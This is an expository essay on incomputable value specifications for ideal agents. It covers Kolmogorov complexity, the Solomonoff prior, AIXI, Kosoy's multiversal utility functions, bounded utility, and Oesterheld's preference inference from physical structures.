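# Incomputable value specifications as guides for computable agents, and the Kolmogorov complexity of human values

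## Incomputable specifications, Kolmogorov complexity and the Solomonoff prior

A value specification is a precise definition of what an agent should bring about. It is usually a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible history of the world, with higher numbers for better histories. Economists and engineers write utility functions for small, familiar sets of outcomes. Some proposals in ethics, decision theory and the theory of artificial intelligence instead sum over all possible universes, or over all possible utility functions, so that the definition still applies if the world is nothing like what its designers imagined. No computer can evaluate such a sum, which raises the question of whether a definition can direct an agent that will never finish working it out. Another question is how long a definition has to be. The answer depends on the complexity-of-value thesis,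 the claim that no short list of rules captures what humans care about.

Suppose the value of an action is defined using every program that a computer can run. Each program takes one of two actions, A or B, as input and prints the history that follows from it. A rule gives each history a score between 0 and 1. Each program has a weight, the weights add up to at most 1, and an action's value is the weighted sum of its scores. A real machine could run these programs for a year and still not know which action is better. Suppose the programs that have finished by then have a total weight of 0.6, and their weighted scores add up to 0.35 for A and 0.25 for B. A leads by 0.1, but programs with a total weight of up to 0.4 are still running, and B will overtake A if enough of them finish with scores that favour B. The machine can be certain that A is better only when A's lead exceeds the most weight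 that the unfinished programs could have.

Waiting longer would settle the matter if every program finished eventually. Some never do.

### The halting problem and degrees of incomputability

The halting problem is the task of deciding, for any program and input, whether the program eventually stops. The answer is obvious for some programs, but for others finding it means solving an open mathematical problem. A program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops when it finds one, halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no single method works for every program. Suppose one did, and call it T. Then someone could write a program D that runs T on D's own text and does the opposite of T's answer, looping forever if T outputs "halts" and stopping if T outputs "runs forever". T is wrong about D either way,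 so T cannot exist. In the example above, some of the outstanding 0.4 may belong to programs that run forever. That share stays outstanding forever, and the machine has no general way to compute its size.

A quantity is incomputable when no program that is guaranteed to finish can calculate it to whatever accuracy we choose. Incomputability comes in degrees, which matter a good deal for an agent that must act on estimates of the quantity.

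The square root of 2 is computable. Name an accuracy, and a program will reach it and stop.

A function is lower semicomputable if some program can approach its value from below, with estimates that never fall. For example, let h(p) be 1 if program p halts and 0 if it does not. A program can estimate h(p) by running p and giving 0 until p halts, then 1 from then on. The estimate is eventually correct for every p, but a 0 after a year of running does not prove that p will never halt. A function is upper semicomputable if some program can approach its value from above, with estimates that never rise. A function that is both is computable, because the gap between the two estimates bounds the error and shrinks to zero.

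The estimates of a limit computable function can rise and fall, as long as they settle. For example, let g(p, q) be 1 if program p halts and program q does not, and 0 otherwise. As both programs run, the estimate starts at 0, changes to 1 if p halts while q is still running, and returns to 0 if q later halts. It changes at most twice, but no algorithm can always determine whether it will change again.

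Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, describe a program of this sort as an anytime algorithm. A user can stop it at any moment and take the current answer, which will be close to correct if the program has run long enough, but nobody knows how long that is. Functions that are not limit computable cannot even be approached by an ordinary computer without a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program halts. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal of a perfect agent must therefore be limit computable to guide practical research.

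The example only just meets that standard. The value of action A alone is lower semicomputable, since each program that finishes can only add to it. But the agent needs the difference between the values of A and B, which can rise or fall as programs finish and is therefore only limit computable. Unless the two actions are exactly tied, the machine's ranking of them eventually becomes correct and stays correct, but nothing signals when this has happened.

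### Kolmogorov complexity

Finite agents also face a limit on memory: a specification has to fit somewhere. Kolmogorov complexity measures how much room an object needs at the very least. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the mid-1960s. According to Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, induction motivated Solomonoff, information Kolmogorov and randomness Chaitin. Fix a universal machine U, meaning a computer that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes U output x:

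$$K(x) = \min\{\, l(p) : U(p) = x \,\}$$

A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A string of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the string will print it. A program can always include its target verbatim, so K(x) is never much more than the length of x. Most strings have a complexity close to that maximum, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the standard result that, among strings of n bits, at least a fraction 1 − 2^-c have a complexity of n − c or more. With c = 10, fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program that saves more than ten bits.

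The conditional Kolmogorov complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when the machine gets another string y for free:

$$K(x|y) = \min\{\, l(p) : U(p, y) = x \,\}$$

If y is a copy of x, the shortest program that outputs y given x needs only a few bits, enough for "print the input", but if y is unrelated to x, having x doesn't make the program shorter. Similarly, specifying human values from scratch takes K(values) bits, while specifying them for a machine that already has detailed data about people takes only K(values | data) bits, which may be far fewer.

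All of these lengths depend on U, but the invariance theorem limits this dependence. For any two suitable universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that K_U(x) and K_V(x) differ by at most c for every string x. This is because a programmer can write an interpreter for one language in the other. Suppose a LISP interpreter written in Python takes 50,000 bits. Then any LISP program can be turned into a Python program by adding 50,000 bits, whatever it prints. That addition is negligible for an object of a billion bits, but it is so much larger than an object of a hundred bits that the theorem barely constrains how the complexity of such an object varies between the two languages.

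A "suitable" machine must also be more than universal. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, gives the example of a machine that accepts a program only if it is written out twice in a row. This machine is universal, since it can run any program, but it doubles every complexity, and no constant bounds the increase. The theorem holds for machines that Vitányi calls optimal, a condition that excludes wasteful designs like this one.

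K can be approached from above. Vitányi's procedure runs every program up to slightly more than the length of x for t steps each and records the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. As t increases, this value never increases, and for some t it equals K(x). But the procedure can't confirm that it has reached K(x), because a shorter program that prints x may still be running. For example, an ordinary file compressor finds no pattern in the digits of pi, so someone who relied on it would put the complexity of a million digits far too high, though a short program prints them all.

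No program can compute K. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is at least a million bits. This second program would contain the routine for K, a loop, and the number one million, which takes 20 bits to write down. If its total length were less than a million bits, it would print a string that no program of under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. If it were longer, changing the million to a billion would add only ten bits, and the number could be raised in this way until it exceeded the program's length. Bédard traces the argument to Berry's paradox, in which a phrase of nineteen syllables describes the smallest number that twenty syllables cannot describe.

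### The Solomonoff prior

K(x) depends on the shortest program alone. The Solomonoff prior takes in every program whose output begins with x, and a program of n bits counts 2^-n:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-l(p)}$$

The asterisk means that anything may follow x. M(x) is the probability that the machine prints something beginning with x when coin flips supply its program. A particular 10-bit program comes up with probability 1/1,024 and a particular 20-bit program with probability 1/1,048,576, so the shorter program gets 1,024 times as much weight.

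For this to work, the weights must add up to at most 1, but they would exceed 1 if every extension of a program counted as another program. The definition therefore counts only programs that do not extend another program in the sum. Bédard illustrates the rule with the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. None begins with another, and their weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 add up to 1. Kraft's inequality guarantees that the total is at most 1 for any such set.

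As a prior, M assigns higher probability to simpler strings, meaning those that shorter programs can produce. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) compares two short Python programs, one that prints zeros forever and one that prints ten zeros and then ones. After ten zeros both fit the data, but the first is shorter, so on a machine resembling Python the prior favours another zero. The number of programs also matters, since a string that many programs produce gets more weight than its shortest program alone would give it.

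Theorists prize M because its predictions are never much worse than those of any computable distribution. For every computable probability distribution ρ, M(x) is at least 2^-K(ρ) times ρ(x), up to a constant factor. *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* states this result for an even wider class. If the true distribution has a 100-bit description, encoding the data with M takes at most about 100 bits more than encoding them with the true distribution, however long the data.

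M is lower semicomputable, because we can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^-n whenever an n-bit program has printed x. Prediction, however, requires a ratio, the weight of x followed by y divided by the weight of x. Both weights rise as more programs print their output, so the estimated ratio can rise or fall. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) proves that this conditional is not lower semicomputable. It is still limit computable, like the difference between actions A and B above.

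Some programs print x and then compute forever without printing another symbol, so M(x) can exceed M(x0) + M(x1), whereas for a proper probability measure the two would be equal. These programs can't be filtered out because, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, no algorithm can recognise them. Some researchers interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, but Wyeth and Hutter think it is just as natural to interpret it as ignorance of what comes next. Anyone defining a utility function over histories has to choose between these interpretations, because under the death interpretation the function must also assign values to histories that break off.

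### AIXI

AIXI is the ideal agent that Marcus Hutter built on this prior in 2000. At each step t it takes an action a and receives a percept e, made up of an observation and a numerical reward r. It entertains every lower semicomputable environment ν as a hypothesis, with a weight w_ν that is larger for simpler environments, and mixes their predictions into one distribution, ξ = Σ w_ν ν. With a lifetime of m steps it then picks

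$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\;\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

AIXI considers each action, averages over the environment's possible responses, assumes it will choose best again at the next step, and so on to the end of its life. No agent does better on average over all these environments, weighted by the prior. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, call this the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal, and note that it does not earn the highest reward in every environment. AIXI's forecasts also inherit a guarantee from Solomonoff's method of prediction, which makes the fewest mistakes on average over all computable environments. AIXI is incomputable. Leike and Hutter showed that it is not even limit computable, though a version that settles for nearly optimal actions is. AIXI also stands outside the world it acts on, which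 Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare to the way a person holding a game controller stands outside the game.

Standard AIXI has no value specification of its own, so whatever sends its rewards determines what counts as good. *Value Under Ignorance* removes that dependence by replacing the sum of rewards with a utility function over whole interaction histories. This version of AIXI is a natural test case because it separates the definition of the good from the ideal, incomputable agent that maximises it.

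### Beliefs, care weights and candidate utility functions

The Solomonoff prior can enter a value specification in three places, and the same 2^-n means something different in each.

In AIXI, the prior expresses the agent's beliefs. The agent does not know which candidate environment is real, and the weights give the probability of each before any evidence comes in. Observations then eliminate candidates. Two agents with different universal machines begin with different priors, but Neth reports that defenders of the prior downplay this difference because the ideal predictors converge as data accumulate.

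The Solomonoff prior can also serve as a set of care weights, which measure how much each universe matters to an agent. *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, represents each possible universe as an infinite sequence of bits and averages a utility function over all of them with Solomonoff's weights. It introduces the weights as a prior probability, but in the comments its author allows another view, on which only the product of weight and utility is meaningful. Both views lead to the same choices. Suppose an agent can improve a universe with a 10-bit program by 1 unit or a universe with a 20-bit program by 500 units. After weighting, the first option is worth 1/1,024 of a unit and the second about 1/2,097, so the agent helps the simpler universe, whether it thinks that universe is likelier or just cares about it more.

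The two readings differ in how evidence affects the weights. An observation can show that the agent does not live in a particular universe, but not that the universe matters less. If the weights measure care, then evidence never removes the effect of choosing one universal machine over another, and changing the machine amounts to changing the utility function, as the essay's author accepts.

A third use applies the prior to utility functions themselves. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, wants to define the good as the satisfaction of preferences in a world that consists only of physics, modelled as a grid of cells that change by fixed rules. Nothing in such a world carries a label saying what it wants. So Oesterheld takes every structure, meaning any arrangement of finitely many cells, and infers its goals with Bayes' theorem:

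$$P(u\,|\,str) = \frac{P(str\,|\,u)\,P(u)}{P(str)}$$

P(str | u) is the probability that an approximately rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would have picked this structure. P(u) is the Solomonoff prior applied to u, which gives contrived goals little weight. For example, a rock is perfectly suited to the goal that exactly this rock should lie exactly here, but that goal takes many bits to specify, and each extra bit halves its prior weight. The value of a history is the sum, over all moments, structures and utility functions u, of u's score for the history times the probability that the structure has u. Only countably many terms are nonzero, because the prior gives incomputable utility functions a weight of zero.

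Here too, the result may depend largely on the prior even after considering the evidence, because a single finite structure can fit a great many utility functions about equally well. Oesterheld says that the resulting definition is incomputable, and that this also makes it hard to find out whether trivial structures with trivial preferences dominate the sum, as they might.

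## Utility functions defined over every possible universe

To compare two actions, an agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The sum is undefined if the agent assigns nonzero probability to even one universe that its utility function does not cover. Consider an agent whose utility function counts certain patterns on the grid of a computer game. If the agent begins to suspect that the grid is a program on a machine in some larger universe, its utility function is undefined for anything outside the grid, including a second copy of the game on another machine. An agent that never completely rules out any universe therefore needs a utility function defined on all of them.

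Vanessa Kosoy, writing as Squark, described how to build one in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, which she posted in 2015. She begins with the physicist Max Tegmark's four levels of possible realities, of which the fourth and widest contains every mathematical structure. Nobody has a clear definition of that collection, which is why her universes are infinite bit sequences instead. Some mathematical structures are too large to fit into such a sequence, but Kosoy argues that an agent can ignore them, because everything it perceives in a finite time fits into finitely many bits. If U(x) is the utility of universe x and μ is the Solomonoff prior, the quantity to maximise is

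$$E[U]=\int U(x)\,d\mu(x)$$

The agent's decisions affect E[U] even though the formula mentions no agent or action, because some of the programs behind μ compute universes that contain copies of the agent, and what those programs print depends on what it decides. Kosoy relies on updateless decision theory, which the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent does not discard universes as observations come in. It considers each policy, or way of responding to anything it might observe, estimates what E[U] would be if it followed that policy, and adopts the policy with the highest estimate.

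Suppose the agent has a copy in universe A, which has a 20-bit program, and another in universe B, which has a 23-bit program. B's weight is 2^-23 / 2^-20, or an eighth, of A's. The copies make identical observations, so they have to act alike. One policy raises A's utility by 0.01, the other raises B's by 0.07, and neither affects the other universe. In units of A's weight, the first is worth 0.01 and the second 0.07/8, or 0.00875, so both copies follow the policy that helps A. They would follow the other only if it raised B's utility by more than 0.08. If the copies could tell their universes apart, a single policy could have each copy help its own.

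### The glider maximiser

Kosoy's main example is set in the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It runs on an endless grid of square cells, each alive or dead. At every step a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Kosoy imagines an agent, G, that lives inside this world and wants gliders. Influence spreads by at most one cell per step, so G can affect only an expanding region V. Its utility for a history h is

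$$U_{GOL}(h)=\sum_t \beta^t\, n_t(h)$$

where n_t(h) is the number of gliders in V at time t, and β is a constant between 0 and 1 that makes later gliders count for less. The discount keeps the total finite. If V starts as a single cell, it contains (2t + 1)² cells after t steps, and with β = 1/2 the discounted number of cells over all time adds up to 34. There are never more gliders than cells, so G's utility stays below 34 whatever it does.

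This version of G assumes that the Game of Life is the whole of reality. To free it from that assumption, Kosoy chooses a code f that translates every possible filling of V with live and dead cells, lawful or not, into a bit sequence and back again. Every universe x then corresponds to some history of V, though for most universes that history is a jumble that breaks Conway's rules almost everywhere. The new utility function is, in slightly simplified notation,

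$$U(x)=\sum_t \beta^t\,\big[\,g_t(x)-\gamma\, b_t(x)\,\big]$$

where g_t counts the gliders in the lawful part of the history, b_t counts the cells that break the rules, and γ is a positive constant. A universe scores well if much of its history obeys the rules and is full of gliders.

One commenter asked how this function could recognise a Game of Life running on his own computer, since a bit-by-bit description of our universe looks nothing like Conway's grid. Kosoy answered that the sum over programs already includes one that finds the game. Let P be a program that computes our universe, and let h now stand for a short program that finds the computer's memory in P's output and prints the cells in the format that f requires. Running P and then h is itself a program, so its output is one of the universes in the sum, and it looks like Conway's grid. If G is in our universe, its actions change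 P's output, and so change the number of gliders in h's output. Much shorter programs print gliders without computing a physical world, but G cannot influence those, so they add the same amount to every policy. A program that reads gliders into the molecules of a rock would have to list the correspondence cell by cell, which would make it so long that it would have very little weight in the sum.

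Another commenter suspected that the construction hid the hard part. If f already picks out gliders in physics, then writing f is most of the work. If it doesn't, Solomonoff induction has to find the high-level description by itself, and the commenter thought it would probably find models of physics instead. Kosoy replied that this objection treats x as the agent's stream of observations, whereas her sequences have no fixed relation to any particular description of the physical world. The programs that matter, she said, are those that print a description of the world in a format f can use. Her reply seems right for gliders, because a few lines of code define a glider exactly.

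Kosoy suggests that human values have the same form. People think with what she calls an innate model, partly genetic and partly acquired in early childhood, which describes the world mostly in terms of humans, their emotions and their interactions. If this model replaces the Game of Life, the agent will care about anything that a short program can decode into it, which she expects to include both biological humans and emulated brains. Her method extends values from a familiar world to all the others, but it doesn't supply those values, and nobody has written down the innate model or a rule for scoring its histories.

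### Why the utility must be bounded

Kosoy requires U to be bounded, so every universe's utility lies between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum. Without a bound, the expected utility of every policy can be infinite or undefined, as de Blanc proved in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009).

The trouble is that large numbers can have short descriptions. A 100-bit program has a weight of only about 8 × 10^-31, but 100 bits could well be enough to describe an environment that gives the agent a utility of 10^100. That environment alone would add about 8 × 10^69 to the expected utility. A few more bits raise the utility from 10^100 to 10^(10^100). Let BB(n) be the largest number that any n-bit program prints before it halts. BB(n) grows faster than every computable function, while the weight of an n-bit program shrinks only as 2^-n.

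De Blanc's proof converts any program that prints a number m into an environment that repeats everything the agent has perceived so far and then delivers perceptions worth at least m, whatever the agent does. Because the conversion is mechanical, a computable function gives a lower limit on the new environment's probability. The largest available m outgrows every computable function, so infinitely many of these environments contribute more than 1 each to the expected utility, and the sum cannot converge. Experience does not help, because these environments fit all past observations and Bayes' theorem never lowers their probability. If the utility function is unbounded in both directions, the expected utility is undefined for every policy, and the agent has no basis for choosing. The proof assumes that a program can verify, from a finite run of perceptions, that utility has passed any given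 level. For computable utility functions, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) had already stated the result in its simplest form, that expected utilities converge if and only if the function is bounded.

De Blanc's theorem covers only agents that care about their own perceptions. He calls this perhaps his most questionable assumption, since it is like supposing that people care about their perception of their family and not about the family. Kosoy's functions apply to universes, so the theorem does not cover them directly, but the same argument works for some of them. Suppose the utility of a universe is the number of 1s before the first 0. An n-bit program can print an enormous number of 1s and then a 0, so the sum diverges as before. In her comments, Kosoy gives the same reason for needing a bound and compares the problem to Pascal's mugging,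 in which a stranger asks for a little money and promises a reward so large that it outweighs any doubt about his honesty.

De Blanc mentions that the agent could instead consider fewer environments or have an incomputable utility function. For example, if utility equals the Kolmogorov complexity of what the agent perceives, it is unbounded, but every policy has a finite expected utility. He thinks bounding the utility function may be the simplest solution.

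One of Kosoy's readers doubted that human utility would be bounded in a universe where people could live forever. Kosoy suggested giving a life of T years a utility of 1 − e^(−T/τ) and an endless life a utility of 2. With τ at 100 years, a life of 500 years is worth 0.993, and any finite number of further years adds less than 0.007. An agent with this function would give up any finite life for an even chance of living forever or dying at once, because the gamble is worth 1 and every finite life is worth less. The reader liked the device but remained unconvinced, and wondered whether Pascal's mugging was a reason to give up numerical utilities.

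Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, objects to changing a theory of finite cases just to get rid of infinities. He assigns divergent sums values among the hyperreal numbers, which include many different infinite numbers, and where infinity plus one is larger than infinity. *PSA* (2026), a LessWrong post, proposes extending the idea to all possible realities and adding everything up with no prior. The post concedes that the value of such a sum would probably depend on the order of its terms. Someone would then have to order the universes, and its author suspects that the only principled order might come from a universal machine, which would bring back something like the Solomonoff prior.

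Even a bounded utility function does not settle how to treat programs that print part of a universe and then nothing more. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment with two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1, and action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance each time of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. If rewards are discounted by half at every step and nothing is credited after the interaction ends, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3. A common repair is to ignore the missing probability and rescale the rest, which makes action 2 the better choice, with a value of 2. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists for utility functions that are continuous, which the far future can change only slightly.

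### The slow fall of the time discount

In the glider example, Kosoy shows that under the Solomonoff prior, a glider that appears after a million steps counts for vastly more than the discount factor β alone implies. With β = 0.99, β alone would make it count for about 10^-4365 as much as a glider that appears at the start.

If a program computes a universe x, a slightly longer program can compute x, discard the first n bits and print the rest. Its output is also a universe, and it begins in what was the distant future of x, so the discount there is still small. The longer program needs only about K(n) extra bits to specify n, so the shifted universe has about 2^-K(n) times the weight of the original. Thirty bits are ample to specify a number around a million, so an event a million steps away keeps a weight of at least roughly 2^-30, or one part in a billion, however steep the discount in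 the utility function. Kosoy believes that 2^-K(n) falls more slowly than any computable discount whose total is finite. An agent with a short-sighted utility function would therefore still care a great deal about the distant future.

The resulting discount is also uneven. The number 10^100 has a very short description, but a typical number of that size takes over 330 bits to describe. The stretch of time beginning at step 10^100 therefore gets far more weight than most nearby stretches.

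### How much to care, or how much one can care

In the comments on Kosoy's essay, Wei Dai objected to this bonus. He accepted that an agent needs some penalty for remote times and places, but saw no reason to care more about a moment because its date happens to be easy to write down. He suggested that the Solomonoff prior might only limit how much a being of finite complexity can care about a universe, rather than determine how much an agent should care. The limit comes from the same inequality that makes the prior predict well, which is that weights generated by a k-bit program can exceed the Solomonoff weights by a factor of at most about 2^k. Dai's agent could choose any weights within that limit. He found the prior plausible as a measure of care mainly because there were no good alternatives.

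Kosoy defended the bonus with a picture of a universal machine that runs on random bits and prints all the universes. Moments that are easy to locate turn up more often at the start of its output, so more copies of them exist. She also argued that without a penalty for remoteness, Boltzmann brains would dominate the sum. These are brains that form by chance out of random matter, and in a long enough future they would far outnumber ordinary ones. Dai asked how anyone could know that reality is like this picture, and which universal machine it runs on. He also asked why only the printed bits should count. A machine that prints the part of a history beginning at some remote date has to compute everything before that date first, and if those hidden computations matter as well, they dilute the bonus.​

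Kosoy admitted that these questions were easier to answer from the opposite view, that only the product of weight and utility is meaningful. This brought her close to Dai's position. If any bounded utility function is allowed, it can change the weights almost arbitrarily, and the Solomonoff factor determines only how the product behaves in the long run. But she noted that the bonus for easily described places remains if the utility function must be computable. Cancelling it exactly would require knowing K(n), which no program can compute.

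Dai had already set out four possible meanings of such weights in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009). If only one world is real, the weights could be beliefs about which one it is. If all worlds are real, they could be beliefs about which one the agent is in. Some worlds could also be more real than others, with the weights measuring how real each one is. Finally, all worlds could be real, with the weights measuring how much the agent cares about each. Dai found every option arbitrary, since even a universal distribution contains information about the choice of machine, and nothing explains where that information came from. He leaned towards interpreting the weights as degrees of care because values are allowed to be arbitrary in a way that beliefs are not.

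A reader replied that if the weights are a matter of preference, it would be much more pleasant to care only about worlds where everything turns out well. Dai asked whether the reader would put all his money into lottery tickets if someone proved to him that all possible worlds exist. If not, he already cares about the worlds in which he loses, and perhaps about simple worlds most of all. This is a good answer to the charge that care weights permit wishful thinking, but it relies on what people happen to care about and gives no reason why they should. *PSA* similarly calls care weights unmotivated, but finds the bonus for easily located people just as hard to accept in an objective prior.

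### Uncomputable universes and the halting oracle

Dai also doubted that the Solomonoff prior covers enough universes, because it gives no weight to a hypothesis that no program can generate. He suggested replacing the universal machine with one that has access to an oracle, which would cover some uncomputable universes, but he did not know how to include every mathematical structure. Kosoy thought the extension unnecessary because the agent is computable and cannot evaluate an uncomputable hypothesis directly, and because in her view only computable objects exist at the fundamental level.

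Dai and Kosoy tested the question on an imaginary alien artefact that seems to be a halting oracle. Every answer that mathematicians can check against ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is correct. Kosoy said the simplest explanation would be that the artefact searches for proofs in ZFC. Dai supposed that it always answers within a fixed time, even in cases that ZFC leaves open. Kosoy said it might be using a stronger theory. Dai answered that any such theory would fail on some programs, while the artefact never fails. Enough testing, Dai said, would rule out the simple theories and make a true oracle look more and more likely, unless the agent had given it a probability of zero from the start.

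Kosoy conceded that she had approached the question from the wrong angle and offered a theorem instead. An infinite sequence x is testable if some program can read any infinite sequence and output probabilities that tend to 1 if the sequence is x and to 0 otherwise. Every testable sequence is computable, because after some stage x is the only sequence whose probability never falls below one half, so a program can find the first bits of x by eliminating every other beginning. The answers of a true halting oracle are uncomputable, so no computable test can distinguish them from all other possible answers.

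The theorem limits what an agent can confirm, but it does not show that an agent should give an oracle no weight. Dai worried that a powerful AI with the assumption built in might be unable to reason its way out of it if it were wrong. *Probabilities are not the right concept* (Matolcsi, 2026) returns to an older version of Dai's example, in which trustworthy and benevolent aliens tell us they have a halting oracle. A prior over computable universes requires us to be certain they are mistaken, and Matolcsi counts this among the reasons not to define probability by a formal prior.

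Ordinary decisions can also depend on whether a program halts. In Dai's example, an AI must decide whether to spend resources searching for a fast way to solve a large class of hard problems, without knowing whether the search will ever succeed. Kosoy replied that, with a suitable utility function, the AI only has to judge whether the search will succeed within some finite time, because a later success would not be worth the resources spent.

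### Scoring a universe by the life of someone born into it

Kosoy's integral adds up value across universes, whereas *A system of infinite ethics* (2021) addresses a problem within a single universe. If a universe already contains infinitely many happy people and infinitely many miserable ones, helping a thousand of them leaves both totals infinite, so adding up welfare gives no basis for preferring one action to another. The proposal instead scores a universe by the satisfaction with life, on a scale from 0 to 1, that you would expect if you knew you would be born into it but not as whom or where. An agent's satisfaction is how satisfied it would report being with the universe and its place in it if it were told everything significant about that universe and given unlimited time to think, if need be.

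Because every score lies between 0 and 1, a tiny chance of infinite good cannot override everything else. But one person can help only finitely many people out of infinitely many. The proposal therefore counts the decisions of everyone similar enough to the agent, in similar enough circumstances, because they will all decide the same way. The description "someone in a world with a person like this, who can help" has a finite length, so there is some chance of being born into that situation, and deciding to help raises the score.

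A commenter objected that the expected value may not exist, because nobody can pick a person uniformly at random from an infinite population. He imagined a machine that creates 1 happy person, then 1 unhappy, 2 happy, 6 unhappy, 24 happy, 120 unhappy, and so on through the factorials. The share of people who are happy is 79% after the group of 24, about 18% after the group of 120, and 85% after the next group of 720, and it never settles on a limit. The proposal's author guessed that the answer should be one half, since a newborn has no idea which kind of period they are in. The commenter replied that one can always get an answer by choosing weights, such as 2^-n for the nth person, but that other weights give a different answer.

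The same commenter then interpreted the proposal as relying on a universal distribution. On his reading, programs generate streams of experience, and shorter programs get more weight. To score a universe, one discards every stream that does not occur in it and averages the utility of the rest. He objected that this gives strange results. A universe with infinitely many happy people and one unhappy person scores the same as one with the numbers reversed, if all the happy lives are identical and all the unhappy ones are too. A single pleasant life with a short program can outweigh a vast number of different unpleasant lives with long ones. And in an infinite universe where everything possible happens somewhere, torturing a man makes no difference to the score, because the life in which he is tortured and the life in which he is spared both occur anyway.

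The commenter had misread the proposal. Its author meant a distribution over descriptions of a person and their circumstances, so torture lowers the expected satisfaction of anyone who fits the victim's description, even if other versions of the victim escape elsewhere. The commenter restated the idea as a distribution over programs that specify a universe and a subject inside it, and agreed that many of his criticisms no longer applied. The author did not object to giving short descriptions more weight, and compared the case of the single pleasant life to a lottery in which nearly everyone gets the same good outcome and a few get various bad ones. The commenter still worried that physically larger beings might count for more because they are easier to locate, though he thought the effect might be small.

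He also called the system "lavishly uncomputable". The author replied that any ethics that respects whatever preferences people have may be uncomputable. For example, someone might want above all to jump up and down if a certain program halts, and never to jump if it runs forever. No general method can determine what would satisfy people like that, whichever prior an ethical system uses.

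## Specifications that read values from agents or their idealised deliberation

Kosoy's method can extend values to every universe, but somebody has to supply the values first. In an indirect specification, the designers tell the agent where to look for values or how to work them out, instead of listing them. The values might come from every physical object in the world, from human brains, from a person with unlimited time to think, or from machines that other civilisations have built.

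### Preferences inferred from physical structures

Economists who formalise utilitarianism usually begin with a list of agents and a utility function for each. Oesterheld argues that the physical world provides neither. Brains obey the same laws as rocks, and preferences result from processes inside bodies, so a complete definition has to determine which objects count as agents and what they want. He therefore treats every structure, or finite arrangement of cells, as a possible agent and infers its goals with Bayes' theorem.

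His worlds generalise cellular automata such as the Game of Life. Each consists of a countable set C of cells, a finite set S of possible cell states, and a rule d that maps each state of the whole world to the next. A history h records the world's state at every time step.

Oesterheld admits that physics contains no "true intentions", so he takes a structure's having the goal u to mean that someone who wanted to maximise u chose this structure for this place and time. The probability of u is then proportional to its Solomonoff prior times P(str@i|u), the likelihood of that choice, where str@i means that the structure str exists at step i. The step i matters because u scores whole histories. Without it, two identical structures in the same place at different times would have the same utility function, and neither could want something only for itself.

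The probabilities of all the structures that could fill the same cells add up to 1, so a goal that almost any structure would serve gives each of them only a small probability. For example, entropy rises almost everywhere, so an organism that raises it gives little evidence of wanting to.

Suppose a structure fills ten cells, each alive or dead, so 1,024 different structures could have been there. Suppose also that there are only three candidate utility functions. The first, u₁, scores every history 0. Someone with that goal would not care which structure to choose, so they would pick this one with probability about 0.001. The other two fit the structure better but take more bits to describe.

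| Utility function | Length in bits | Prior weight | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ (constant) | 2 | 1/4 | 0.001 | 0.00025 | 3.6% |
| u₂ | 4 | 1/16 | 0.1 | 0.00625 | 89.4% |
| u₃ | 10 | 1/1,024 | 0.5 | 0.00049 | 7.0% |

The structure is five times as likely under u₃ as under u₂, but u₃ takes six more bits to specify, so its prior weight is 1/64 that of u₂. This makes u₂ almost thirteen times as probable as u₃.

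The structure's welfare is the average of the candidates' scores, weighted by the posteriors:

$$U_{str@i}=\sum_u P(u\,|\,str@i)\,u(h)$$

Let u₂ score history h 0.3 higher than history h′, and let u₃ score h′ 1 point higher than h. If the structure exists in both histories, its welfare is about 0.20 higher in h, since 0.894 × 0.3 − 0.070 × 1 = 0.198. The constant function adds 0 to its welfare in both histories, so it never affects a comparison. Oesterheld relies on this to avoid deciding which objects are alive or conscious, because he expects meaningless structures to have high posteriors only for constant functions.

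The value of a history is the total welfare of all structures at all times. Every finite set of cells counts as a structure, so a brain enters the sum once as a whole and again for each of its parts. The functions u and 2u describe the same preferences, but 2u counts for twice as much. Oesterheld leaves this old problem of comparing people's utilities unsolved, though he notes that scores between 0 and 1 would allow normalisation. The sum can also diverge or depend on the order of its terms. He suggests comparing two histories in such cases by subtracting one's terms from the other's before adding them up, and he accepts that some pairs may be incomparable.

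Oesterheld says his definition is incomputable because it sums over all structures, utility functions and states, and because it uses the Solomonoff prior. No program can evaluate it, even for a simulated world in which every cell is visible. Applying it to our world would also require translating it into real physics and obtaining complete information about every particle. The term P(str@i|u) raises a separate problem because it depends on what a rational agent would choose, and decision theorists still disagree about that.

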